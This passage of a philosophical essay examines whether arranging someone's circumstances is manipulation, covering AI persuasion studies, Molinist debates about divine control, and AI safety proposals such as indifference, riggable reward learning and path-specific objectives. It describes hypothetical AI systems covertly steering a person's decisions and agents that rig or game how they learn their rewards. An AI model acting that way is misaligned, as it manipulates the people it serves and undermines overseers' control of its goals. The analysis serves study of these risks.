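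Suppose an arranger wants someone to do a certain thing and can choose which of several situations to put him in. The chance that he will do it is 5% in the least favourable situation and 90% in the most favourable. If the situation comes about at random, with each equally likely, the chance is 30%, the average over all of them. If the arranger chooses the situation, the chance is 90%. The arranger raises the chance without changing him, by finding out how he tends to respond to each situation and picking the one that suits its purpose.

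Suppose its plan needs ten such acts in a row, and each has the same range of chances whatever happened before. To raise an officer who distrusts alarms, for instance, it might need a boy to take up engineering, join the air-defence forces and then make eight further choices. An arranger that fixes all ten situations at the start succeeds only if he makes every choice as planned, but one that keeps watching can try again after each miss. If its second attempt also has a 90% chance of working, both attempts fail at a given step only one time in a hundred.

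| How the situations come about | Chance of one act | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30% | about 6 in a million |
| Arranger plans all ten at the start | 90% | about 35% |
| Arranger corrects each miss once | 99% | about 90% |
| Arranger corrects each miss up to twice | 99.9% | about 99% |

Certain foresight is therefore unnecessary. An arranger that is wrong one time in ten can still get the outcome it wants nine times in ten over a long plan, if it can intervene again. Deery and Nahmias accept that the light-cone limit doesn't prevent this, but they object that a manipulator who stands by to correct someone has a kind of control that ordinary determinism doesn't involve. That is a fair objection to using such a manipulator to refute compatibilism, but it gives the person being steered no reason to worry less.

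The figures for corrections depend on a second attempt working as well as the first. That is plausible if the world is indeterministic and the person could go either way each time. In a deterministic world, the 10% failure rate can only reflect the arranger's ignorance. Perhaps nine in ten people who resemble this man would respond to the situation, and he is the tenth. Then the same situation will fail again, and the arranger must learn from the failure and find one that suits him better. Simply repeating an attempt therefore works better on someone whose choices are undetermined.

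This is awkward for a libertarian who thinks that being able to do otherwise on each occasion is enough for freedom. At each of the ten steps, the person could have done something else, and nothing determined that he wouldn't. Yet an onlooker who knew about the correcting arranger could reasonably be 90 percent confident of the final outcome. Carl's daily snacking raised the same difficulty about how choices add up when he could have resisted each one, and this difficulty doesn't depend on whether determinism is true.

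### How well AI systems change minds

The arranger in the calculation knows how likely someone is to act in each situation. The strongest recent evidence about AI concerns a narrower skill, changing people's minds in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first released in June 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI) and other institutions.

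In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a control group who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. The elite debaters raised it by about 8 points, or nearly 10 after the researchers had coached them with the AI that had outperformed them.

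The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

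Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans. These figures include anyone who would have changed their mind anyway. A 48% success rate is high for a short chat with a stranger, but it is far below 90%. A plan that needed ten such conversions would succeed less than one time in a thousand. If each failure were followed by a second attempt, and we generously assume that it worked just as well, the plan would succeed about 4% of the time.

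The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the AI's effect on a new donation was also undetectable. Fading matters little to a standing arranger, which needs Petrov to stay persuaded only until morning, but a lifelong arranger would need influences that last or would have to renew them for decades.

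These experiments measured average changes and did not test whether an AI could predict what a particular person would decide. Of the 14 participant characteristics the researchers examined, only two reliably affected the size of the AI's lead over humans. The lead was larger among people who were initially less favourable to the proposal and among those who knew less about the issue. Knowing these two things about Petrov would not tell an arranger whether a talkative engineer or an old friend would keep him from the telephone. The AI also had paid, consenting participants, whom it had not chosen and whose surroundings it could not change. In this respect it was more like the engineer than the arranger who seats him.

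Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell when the AI's claims were inaccurate. This worrying finding does bear on how much credit the arranged Petrov deserves. So far the engineer has usually told the truth, which is one reason it seems right to praise Petrov for listening to him. An arranger that cared only about the result would have no reason to choose an honest engineer.

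## Is a God who picks circumstances for free people a manipulator?

A machine that steers people by talking to them will sometimes fail, even if it can try again. Theologians have long discussed an arranger that never fails. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, held that God determines nobody's choices yet controls all of history by deciding whom to create and what situations to put them in. Modern Molinists believe in libertarian freedom, so they can't defend God by arguing that determinism is harmless. If their God is a manipulator, it is because he arranges people's circumstances.

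### What God knows before creating

Molinists want to reconcile the belief that God controls everything that happens with the belief that people do wrong freely and deserve blame for it. To do this, they order God's knowledge by what depends on what, not by time. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge*, God's knowledge that one plus one is two depends on understanding what "one" and "plus" mean, but there was never a time when God didn't know the sum.

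Molinists hold that God first knows every necessary truth, meaning every truth that could not have been otherwise, such as the truths of arithmetic. God then knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. Using this knowledge, God decides what to create, and so knows everything that will happen. Molinists call the knowledge of what people would do *middle knowledge* because it comes between God's knowledge of necessary truths and the knowledge that depends on God's decision.

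John Laing, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, uses his own marriage as an example. If John asked Stefana to marry him, she would accept. This is not a necessary truth, because she could have refused. Nor did God make it true, because Molinists think that nobody can cause another person to accept freely. But God can make sure that John asks. In the Molinists' terms, God *strongly actualizes* an event by causing it, and *weakly actualizes* it by putting someone in a situation where they will freely bring it about. Arrangers rely on weak actualization. (What could make it true that Stefana would accept, if nothing determines her answer, is the subject of a separate dispute.)

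Middle knowledge has to cover situations in full detail. Knowing that Petrov would keep quiet after breakfast with the engineer wouldn't help God much if Petrov would speak up after the same breakfast and a call from a general. Thomas Flint, a leading modern Molinist, therefore counts everything that causally affects a person's choice as part of the situation.

God has to work with whatever the facts are about what people would freely do. Suppose that Phil would freely drink coffee in a certain situation. Hartman, in *Counterfactuals of Freedom and the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, points out that God then can't create a world in which Phil is in that situation and freely abstains, although such a world is possible. He calls God's control over free acts significant but not total. Bergmann (2024), in *Modest Molinism*, defends Molinism and calls the same control "full" in a restricted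 sense, meaning that God can bring about any free act that somebody would perform in some situation they could be in, and that no free act happens outside God's plan.

Rubio (2024), in *Still Another Anti-Molinist Argument*, considers the possibility that there is only one life each possible person would lead if they existed. If Smith's life included a conversation with Jones, then God could not create Smith without Jones, and God would choose little except which groups of people exist. A one-off arranger faces a milder version of this limit. It can offer Petrov any breakfast companion, but it can't choose how he would respond to each.

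### Dust from before the Big Bang

Molinists hold that God puts people in situations knowing what they will do there. William Hasker and Nick Trakakis object that this is manipulation and that it takes away people's freedom. Bergmann thinks that "manipulation" is a natural, though questionable, word for what God does, and that the critics still need an argument for their claim about freedom.

Dean Zimmerman tries to strengthen the objection by describing kinds of control that he thinks Molinists must accept as possible. Hartman illustrates one with Alice, who is torn between telling the truth and lying. A complete description of her situation includes the entire history of the world, so if a few specks of dust had lain differently before the Big Bang, she would be in a different situation, even if her thoughts and feelings were the same. What Alice would do in one situation doesn't follow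 from what she would do in another. So perhaps she would tell the truth if the dust lay in one pattern and lie if it lay in another, and God could get her to lie by choosing the second pattern. Zimmerman finds it incredible that anyone could steer a free choice in this way.

He then imagines that God could do this to everyone. If facts about what people would do can occur in any combination, then in some possible combination God could get any possible person to do any possible act by making a seemingly irrelevant change. Zimmerman calls worlds like this "voodoo worlds". God could choose what people in them decide, even though they would seem to decide for themselves. Zimmerman is tempted to say that being free *means*, in part, not being under someone else's complete control, though he admits he can't prove it.

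Bergmann answers the dust example by arguing that people choose in the light of their mental states, so God can steer a choice only by changing something that belongs to those states or can affect them. Ancient dust does neither, so God can't steer Alice by moving it. Zimmerman thinks Molinists aren't entitled to this rule, because they say that nothing about Alice makes it true that she would lie. That leaves it unclear why only facts that affect her mind should matter. Bergmann replies that what is relevant to a choice is a different question from what makes a fact about the choice true.

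That reply is consistent but a little convenient, because Molinists have no explanation of why these facts should obey the rule. Zimmerman's example, however, is disturbing only because we are so sure that dust has nothing to do with Alice's choice, and if he relies on that conviction, he can hardly object when Molinists share it.

The rule doesn't exclude porridge, which affects Petrov's mood and therefore his mental states. This case is still somewhat strange in the way the dust example is, because the porridge influences Petrov without bearing on the question he is trying to answer.

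Bergmann grants that God might also have complete control over everybody by changing things that affect people's minds, rather than dust, but he doubts whether we know that such control is possible. We may see no reason why the facts about what people would do couldn't occur in every combination, but that isn't the same as seeing that every combination is possible. Kvanvig, in *Molinism*, a review of a collection of essays, agrees that Molinists needn't accept every combination. But they use some combinations in other arguments, including a famous reply to the problem of evil, so he thinks they should say which ones they accept. Bergmann concedes that his doubt has limited value, since he can't rule out complete control.

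### Whether anyone could have refused

Flint replies more directly that Zimmerman has given no argument that a person under complete control can't be free, and that Zimmerman's stories shouldn't move Molinists or well-informed people who are undecided. Zimmerman complains that Molinists who say this are trying to stare him down. But Flint seems right that the burden of proof is on Zimmerman, who accuses Molinists of a contradiction without deriving one.

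Flint also argues that people have a power that God lacks over the facts about what they would freely do. Suppose that Bergmann would freely do a certain thing in a certain situation, and that he is in that situation and does it. Since he acts freely, he is able to refrain. If he had refrained, it would have been false that he would do it in that situation. God can't change what people would freely do, so in this respect God's plan also depends on people.

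Unlike Diana, who had to calculate what Ernie would do, God knows what Ernie would choose without working it out from anything that determines his choice.

But Flint's point is harder to accept when God creates someone *because* of what they will do. William Lane Craig, another Molinist, discusses a case in which God puts you in a situation knowing what you will choose, and would not have put you there if you had been going to choose otherwise. Craig accepts that you then cannot choose otherwise in that situation, but he thinks you still choose freely because nothing causes you to choose as you do. He therefore gives up the power to do otherwise that Flint relies on.

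A case from Bruce Langtry helps show why the question is difficult. A prison governor can predict, five minutes ahead, when a prisoner will form the intention to leave. She keeps the doors unlocked unless she predicts an attempt, and then she has them locked in time to stop it. Langtry thinks there is an obvious sense in which no prisoner is free to leave. A governor with middle knowledge wouldn't need locks, because she could admit only people who would never try the doors. Nobody would leave her prison either, but any inmate who pushed a door would find it open. It seems much less obvious that these inmates aren't free to leave, even though the governor is just as certain that they will stay.

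Certain foresight leaves the inmates' freedom intact if what matters is that the doors are open, but they are as badly off as Langtry's prisoners if what matters is that the governor has made sure nobody leaves. Kvanvig finds the same disagreement between Zimmerman and Craig. Zimmerman holds that an act isn't free if it is under another person's control, causal or not, while Craig asks whether the act is up to the person who does it. Kvanvig suggests that Molinists may be closer to compatibilists than people have supposed.

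Ken Perszyk has argued for a similar conclusion. Many incompatibilists rely on the *consequence argument*. Roughly, if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the distant past, and since neither of these is up to us, our acts aren't either. Perszyk makes a parallel argument against Molinism, replacing the laws with facts about what people would do. *Molinists (Still) Cannot Endorse the Consequence Argument* (2015) defends his argument against the reply that the two differ in a relevant way. If Perszyk is right, a Molinist who says that Eve could have refused the fruit loses a popular reason for saying that Ernie, in his deterministic world, could not have done otherwise.

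### The man with the donkey

In Luke's gospel, Jesus sends disciples to fetch a donkey and tells them that if its owner objects, they should say the Lord needs it. They say this, and the owner lets them take it. Jesus seems to have known that these words would work. Zimmerman says that if people in a voodoo world aren't free, then neither is the donkey's owner. Bergmann accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion, that because the owner seems free, people in a voodoo world are free too.

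Bergmann mainly argues that it would be strange if people were free when God controls everything they actually do, but not when he controls everything they might do. That seems right about freedom on any single occasion. The donkey case is still a weak test of control, because the disciples tell the owner truthfully who wants his donkey and he can weigh this for himself, like Petrov listening to an honest engineer. Readers who call the owner free may be reacting to the honest request. We would learn more from a case in which Jesus told the disciples to hum a certain tune, knowing that it would somehow make the owner agree.

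Bergmann also thinks the word "manipulation" is misleading because it suggests bad motives and a lack of respect for the person being influenced. Parents sometimes rightly influence even their grown children's free choices, though well-meaning parents can go too far. Bergmann holds that God may exercise more control than a parent because God is our creator, and that a perfect being would never let respectful control become harmful. He adds that knowing about God's control assures us that everything will turn out well in the end.

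Bergmann addresses his last argument to Open Theists such as Zimmerman, who believe that God doesn't know in advance exactly what free people will do. Even their God understands everyone's motives, weaknesses and history, and can change everyone's surroundings, so this God could influence people far more effectively than parents influence children or con artists influence their victims. He argues that it would be loving to use this power for people's good. An Open Theist who agrees can't object that a good God would refuse to control people in the Molinist way.

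The argument has some force against Open Theists, but it concerns what God may do, whereas Zimmerman objected that people under complete control aren't free. An Open Theist could approve of a God who influences people a great deal and still deny that those people would be free if the influence could never fail.

### What explains Eve's sin

Climenhaga and Rubio (2021), in *Molinism*, offer an argument of the kind that Flint said was missing. They ask what explains a person's act, without relying on the idea of control. They use diagrams in which arrows run from each fact to the facts it influences. The arrows never form a loop, because nothing can explain itself.

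In the Genesis story, a serpent tempts Eve and she sins. According to Molinists, it was true before creation that Eve would sin if a serpent tempted her. God took this into account in deciding to create her and let the serpent tempt her, and that decision influenced everything she went on to do. So the truth about what Eve would do and God's decision both come before her sin in the order of explanation. Together they guarantee it, because she will sin if the serpent tempts her, and God has decided to let that happen. The same reasoning applies to every earlier act or thought of Eve's that affected her choice.

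Climenhaga and Rubio conclude that facts that come before anything Eve does fully explain her sin, along with everything she contributed to it. Their other premise is that nobody acts freely if this is true of their act. They support it with cases:

- God wants Cuthbert to buy an iguana and has installed a mechanism that will make him buy one if he doesn't decide to. He decides to buy it by himself, so the mechanism does nothing. The purchase was certain, but nothing guaranteed his decision. He buys the iguana freely.
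- In Pereboom's Case 1, the neuroscientists' button fully explains Plum's decision and everything he contributes to it, so he doesn't act freely.
- Plum finds out about the neuroscientists. He wants White dead and is afraid of losing his nerve, so he leaves them money and an anonymous note asking them to press the button. The button again makes him decide to kill her, but he acts freely because nothing guaranteed that he would leave the bribe.

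These verdicts are attractive, and the premise explains them well. Flint could answer that Eve herself makes it true that she would sin. But her sin depends on God's decision to create her, and God's decision depends on the truth about what she would do. If that truth depended on her sin, the explanation would be circular.

Craig and Flint have objected that "comes before" is ambiguous in earlier arguments of this kind. They say God's decision helps to *cause* Eve's situation, but the truth about what she would do doesn't cause God to know it. Climenhaga and Rubio answer that explanations often combine causes with things that aren't causes. If a friend bets a dollar that eight people picked at random were all born on different days of the week, he will lose, because there are only seven days. The arithmetic helps to explain why he hands over the dollar, even though it doesn't cause anything.

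A Molinist could say instead that Eve's nature explains both the truth about what she would do and her sin, so the sin comes from her. Climenhaga and Rubio reply that her nature could have been different and that she did nothing to make it what it is, so her sin seems to be a matter of luck. Galen Strawson raised the same worry about everyone. A Molinist could also consistently drop libertarianism and reject the premise about freedom, but Climenhaga and Rubio point out that the main reason for accepting Molinism was to preserve libertarian freedom.

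Their argument treats foresight and planning differently. If God merely foresaw that Eve would sin, then her sin would explain God's knowledge, and the knowledge would be harmless. The problem arises when God's knowledge of what she would do helps to explain why she does it. Armstrong similarly distinguished knowing what a meal will do from choosing it for that reason, but he didn't require the plan to be certain to succeed.

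### Could God blame Ernie?

Todd has used a designing God in another argument against compatibilism. Suppose God creates a deterministic world in order to get Ernie to do something wrong, and then blames him for it. Todd thinks God would have no right to blame him. But God may have had a good reason for wanting the act to happen, and so may have done nothing wrong. If Ernie is blameworthy, as compatibilists allow, it is hard to see why God would have no right to blame him. Todd concludes that Ernie isn't blameworthy.

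Matt King replies that someone can lose the standing to blame others without having done anything wrong. Suppose a man talks his friend into missing a meeting for what seems an excellent reason. He can't reasonably complain that the friend wasn't there, but the other people at the meeting can. Similarly, Ernie's neighbours may be able to blame him even if God can't. A compatibilist can also accept Todd's judgement about the case but deny that it shows compatibilism is false, which is how Justin Capes responded to Todd's argument about reduced blame.

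Eve's case tests Todd's explanation, because in the Molinist story nothing determines her choice. If God created her and the serpent so that she would sin, it seems almost as odd for God to blame her as for Ernie's creator to blame him. Anyone who agrees has a reason to think that the planning removes God's standing to blame her, and that determinism has little to do with it. It would be similarly odd for the machine that arranged Petrov's breakfast to praise him for keeping quiet, though other people still could.

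### A superintelligence in God's place

Flint's demand for an argument isn't specific to God, so an AI's defenders can make the same demand. If nobody has shown that infallible control removes freedom, it is even harder to show that fallible control does.

Petrov is also in a better position than Eve, because he can prove the arranger wrong. An AI predicts from causes, such as his habits, his past decisions and what similar officers have done. If he picks up the telephone, its forecast was wrong. Eve could not have proved God wrong, because if she had been going to refuse the fruit, God would have known it. On the night of the warning, Petrov's existence also doesn't depend on his keeping quiet, so the difficulty Craig accepted doesn't arise.

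Climenhaga and Rubio's argument doesn't apply to him either, unless determinism is true. If the engineer makes it 90% likely that Petrov will keep quiet, nothing that comes before Petrov's decision, including the conversation, guarantees it. If determinism is true, earlier facts do guarantee his silence, but they would even if nobody had arranged his breakfast.

Bergmann's moral defences carry over to a superintelligence much less well. A superintelligence isn't a perfect being, and its builders' good intentions wouldn't make it one. It also didn't create Petrov. People made the machine, so any special rights that creators have over what they create would belong to people. Bergmann's nearest comparison is with parents, but a canteen machine isn't Petrov's parent, and even parents can go too far with adult children. A machine that arranged his circumstances throughout his life would do much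 of what parents do, but it still wouldn't have a parent's role.

God also has fewer ways than an AI to avoid the problem. A God with middle knowledge who creates anyone at all puts them in situations knowing what they will do. At most, God could choose those situations for reasons other than what people will do in them, as a bare foreseer does. An AI could often leave the seating to chance, avoid finding out how Petrov responds to engineers, or tell him what it is doing. If it could easily have refrained from influencing him, it needs a better excuse than God does.

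An AI could still defend itself with Bergmann's argument about Open Theists. Their God, like the AI, predicts what people will do from their motives and surroundings, and Bergmann thinks it loving to use such knowledge for people's good. It would be hard to admire an AI that foresaw a nuclear war and could prevent it by moving a chair, but left the chair alone. But con artists use the same knowledge, and Bergmann relies on God's perfection to guarantee that God won't act like one. Nothing guarantees that a machine won't, so somebody has to check, and Petrov can't check an influence he doesn't know about. Believers at least know that God has a plan, even if they don't know its details.

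So the defences of God that also work for the machine are mostly about whether Petrov is free, and the ones that don't are about whether he has a complaint. A libertarian could hold that he kept quiet freely and that the machine had no right to arrange it.

The table compares God with the four arrangers on the question of freedom. It assumes that nothing determines Petrov's choice and that the arrangers predict him well but not perfectly.

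| View | God with middle knowledge | Bare foreseer | One-off arranger | Standing arranger | Lifelong arranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman: not under another's complete control | Unfree | Free | Free | Doubtful, if it can always find another persuasive colleague | Doubtful, if it could have made almost anything of him |
| Flint and Bergmann: control doesn't rule out freedom | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free |
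| Craig: nothing causes the choice | Free, even if he could not have done otherwise | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Climenhaga and Rubio: earlier facts don't fully explain the act | Unfree | Free | Free | Free | Free |

Climenhaga and Rubio's row depends on the difference between a very high probability and a guarantee. If the standing arranger gets what it wants 99.9% of the time, they would count Petrov as free under the arranger but unfree under God. A libertarian can defend this by saying that freedom depends on whether something is left for Petrov to settle, however unlikely he is to settle it against the plan. But Petrov would probably notice no difference, and the arranger would have almost as little reason as God to worry about what he might do.

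Zimmerman's view fits that reaction better, since control can be more or less complete. Trakakis likewise allowed that God's plan might diminish people's freedom without removing it. If freedom declines as another agent's control grows, then Petrov loses very little freedom to the one-off arranger and much more to an arranger with an unlimited supply of colleagues. This is plausible, but it depends on the claim about control that Zimmerman couldn't prove, and anyone who believes the donkey's owner was free has some reason to doubt that claim.

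## Can a superintelligence that must influence people avoid manipulating them?

Armstrong introduced the example of Petrov's breakfast in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* as a puzzle about how a machine should behave. A butler AI is responsible for feeding Petrov and knows what each breakfast will lead to. It can serve porridge, serve eggs or let him go hungry. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, because hunger will affect his decision too.

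Armstrong thinks it would be foolish to keep an AI ignorant so that it couldn't manipulate anyone. He instead proposes a form of indifference, in which the AI knows how its acts affect people's decisions but doesn't take that influence into account when choosing what to do. He adds that it will be important to define this exactly.

### What indifference costs

Suppose porridge is worth 5 as a breakfast and eggs are worth 8, because Petrov prefers eggs. His keeping quiet about the missiles is worth 100.

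| | Porridge | Eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Value as a breakfast | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that Petrov keeps quiet | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Score if the butler counts its influence | 5 + 90 = 95 | 8 + 20 = 28 |
| Score if it uses a fixed chance of 0.5 | 5 + 50 = 55 | 8 + 50 = 58 |

A butler can serve Petrov porridge or eggs. Eggs are slightly nicer, but the chance that he makes a report that could start a war is 80% after eggs and 10% after porridge. A butler that takes this influence into account serves porridge. An indifferent butler scores both meals as if the chance were the same, so it serves eggs. Any fixed chance gives this result, because it adds the same amount to both scores.

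Giving the influence a small weight might avoid this. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested combining a measure of how well people can still get what they want with a measure of how far their choices still come from them. He thought the right weights would prevent most manipulation but still allow the AI to steer Petrov when that would save the world. In this example, it is enough for the butler to count Petrov's silence at 5% of its value, because porridge then scores 9.5 and eggs score 9. But the same weight would permit any other manipulation for which the AI saw large enough stakes, and a superintelligence might see large stakes in many everyday decisions.

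Indifference could also protect against the butler being wrong about what is good. Suppose that silence is really worth −100. Porridge is then worth −85 and eggs −12, so a butler that mistakenly aims for silence does 73 points of damage. If it is right about silence, it does 67 points of good. On these figures it should count its influence whenever it is more than about 52% likely to be right, so indifference looks like poor protection for a single breakfast. It looks better for a machine that feeds millions of people, because its mistakes would all push in the same direction, and its breakfasts would also influence the people who might have noticed them.

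### Blue shoes and a note on the menu

Another reader proposed a different way to think about manipulation. If you ask an AI to help you choose shoes, and you would have ended up with blue ones whatever you had wanted at the start, the AI has probably manipulated you. An AI that doesn't manipulate people would help them learn more, and their choices would depend on what they wanted.

This test resembles the earlier one of which cause of an act would survive changed conditions, but it varies only what the person wants. We need to know more about the porridge to judge whether serving it is manipulation. If the porridge would stop even an officer who was eager to report from reporting, serving it fails. If it only sways someone who already doubts the satellites, serving it may pass.

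A third reader objected that a shop assistant could say, "We only have blue shoes in stock," and be telling the truth. Evidence raises the same difficulty. If the engineer could prove that the satellites were faulty, almost any officer would keep quiet, whatever he had wanted that morning, but the engineer would not have manipulated him. The test works better if it also varies the facts. If the missiles had been real, an honest adviser would have led Petrov to make the report, while an arranger that only wanted silence would still have kept him quiet.

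Another objection is that people can apply the test only if they can tell what they would have chosen had they wanted different things, and an AI might influence that judgement too. The proposer replied that the test was his best current way to think about manipulation, not a definition that could withstand unlimited pressure.

A simpler remedy is to tell Petrov about the influence. Under this proposal, the butler may take its influence into account as long as it explains what it knows about how breakfast will affect his later choices, so that he can resist the influence if he doesn't endorse it. The reader who suggested this admitted that a very intelligent machine can explain only so much to a human.

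Another problem is who decides what to tell Petrov. A butler that counts its influence will know what each explanation would lead to, so it could choose its words as carefully as it chose the porridge. Telling Petrov therefore helps most if the butler has to follow a rule it can't change, such as always printing the likely effect on the menu.

Even then, he might read the menu and order eggs. One reader added versions of the story to illustrate this. In one, a clairvoyant and Petrov agree on which kinds of influence are fair, and the clairvoyant then persuades him in conversation. In another, the clairvoyant fully respects Petrov's choice even though it is unreasonable, and a nuclear war follows.

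Agreement in advance is also the answer to the reader who asked why an AI shouldn't change us when we hire psychotherapists, fitness instructors and teachers to do that. Adults who hire a therapist know roughly what they are paying for and can stop going, whereas Petrov didn't hire the butler to calm him down.

### Asking the right parent

Armstrong had another reason to worry about manipulation, which arises when machines learn their goals from people. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues gave an early formal treatment of the problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). A *reward function* is a rule that sets how much each outcome is worth to a machine. If a machine is still learning its reward function while it tries to earn reward, it may have a reason to influence what it learns.

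Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is the easier way to earn reward. The outcome depends on what the child knows about the parents:

- If both parents will give the same answer, but the child doesn't know which, then asking either of them just reveals a fact. The learning is *uninfluenceable*, which means that the right reward function depends only on how the world is and not on what the learner does.
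- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask. The learning is *riggable*. The child will ask its mother even if that costs a point whichever career is right, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child expects the same thing from both. The learning is *unriggable*, which means that nothing the learner does changes the reward function it can expect on average. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because when the parents disagree the result still depends on whom the child asks.

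An unriggable machine can still manipulate. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a machine that will play chess as white or black depending on a coin toss, and is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded for losing instead. Swapping doesn't change the average, since the machine is still equally likely to be rewarded for a win by white or by black. It will swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

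They also trained simulated agents on a small grid with a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask them which career was right. Without asking, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it went straight for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct one.

Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the goal to something the machine can't affect. If you tell a machine to pursue whatever goal you write down an hour from now, it can write the note itself. If you tell it to pursue the goal you *would* have written had you never switched it on, forging the note gains it nothing. This remedy takes a lot of preparation. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify the learning process while the machine is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable.

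Suppose the butler's job is to help Petrov do whatever he decides, and helping him stay silent is easier than helping him report. A riggable butler would serve porridge so that Petrov stays silent and its job is easier, while an uninfluenceable butler would have no such reason. But if the message in the envelope were "keep Petrov quiet", an uninfluenceable butler would serve porridge too. These definitions rule out steering people to change the machine's own goals, but not steering them to achieve those goals.

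### Scoring an act as if it had no influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give the closest formal version of Armstrong's indifference in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what we want for it and deliberate action can easily make it worse. A person's political beliefs are an example. They want an AI to have no incentive to control the delicate parts, not even to give people the "right" beliefs.

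They draw a diagram with arrows from the AI's act to everything it affects, and from those things to the AI's score. The AI has an incentive to control something if a path runs from the act through that thing to the score. To remove the incentive to control the delicate part, they score each act as though that part had turned out as it would have after some default act. The fixed chance of 0.5 in the butler example has the same effect, if 0.5 is Petrov's chance of keeping quiet when the butler leaves breakfast to somebody else.

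The choice of default also affects the butler's other decisions. Suppose the butler must decide at breakfast whether to stock a fallout shelter, which costs 2 points and is worth 10 if Petrov makes the report. With a default chance of silence of 0.5, stocking the shelter gains 3 points on average, so the butler does it. If porridge is the default, the chance of silence is 0.9 and stocking the shelter loses a point on average. The butler then serves eggs and leaves the shelter empty, although it knows that Petrov will probably make the report. An AI that ignores its influence on one thing must also use the wrong probabilities in other decisions that depend on that thing.

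Farquhar and colleagues warn that an AI without an incentive to affect something may still affect it by accident. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that accidental effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs might be like that, because most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions. Petrov's decision isn't stable, since an innocent plate of eggs makes a report very likely. By their own standard, the method is a poor fit for the butler.

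### Definitions since 2025

Earlier writers on AI disagreed about whether manipulation requires an intention. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines manipulation without requiring one, and its definition is broad enough to include showing people pictures of the dangers of smoking. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats intent as one of four dimensions, along with incentives, covertness and harm. The porridge-serving butler has an incentive, works covertly and, on most views, has an intention. But it does Petrov no obvious harm, so whether it manipulates him depends on how important harm is to manipulation.

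Recent definitions of manipulation are often stated in words rather than mathematically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as influencing someone in order to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, in contrast to rational persuasion by honest arguments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as deliberately circumventing or weakening the target's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly describes it as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, often covertly.

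The narrower definition resembles the dominant view that Gorin questions. Under both, an arranger that seats Petrov beside a truthful engineer isn't manipulating him. Under the broader definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is, because Petrov doesn't know why he is sitting there.

The philosopher Michael Klenk's *indifference criterion*, which *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies to AI, gives a reason to prefer the broader definition. On this criterion, an influence is manipulative if it is intended to be effective and the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain it. The engineer does reveal reasons, but the arranger chose him because he would be effective, and would have chosen a liar or a bowl of porridge if that had worked better. Armstrong uses "indifference" in a nearly opposite sense, since he wants an AI that is indifferent to its influence,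 while Klenk objects to influence that is indifferent to reasons.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, assume that an AI will inevitably change what people want, and they limit how far and how fast. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance, at time *t*, between a person's average preferences under the AI's policy and those under a baseline policy. The AI must keep each Δ(*t*) below one limit and their sum below another.

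The limit on each Δ(*t*) would catch a sudden transformation like Sally's, and the limit on the sum would catch an arranger who changes someone a little at a time, which Mele's condition about sudden changes misses. Neither limit depends on what the AI intended. But because both use averages, they have the same weakness as unriggable learning. Suppose an arranger tossed a coin to decide whether to raise Petrov to trust every alarm or none. His preferences, averaged over the two outcomes, might match the baseline exactly, although the arranger would have radically changed him either way.

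Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that choosing a baseline is a value judgement. For a tutoring program, they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor rather than with no teaching. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing path leads to addiction or violence.

If we apply the same kind of limit to Petrov's decision, the result depends heavily on the baseline. If he normally eats eggs, serving porridge changes his chance of keeping quiet by 0.7 and serving eggs doesn't change it. If he normally eats porridge, the reverse is true. We can calculate how far a butler departs from normal, but people have to decide what normal is and whether it deserves protection.

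The table shows whether the arranger manipulates Petrov under each definition, assuming, as before, that the engineer and the colleagues tell him the truth and that nobody tells him about the arranger.

| Definition | Bare foreseer | One-off arranger | Standing arranger | Lifelong arranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong: choosing an act for its influence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
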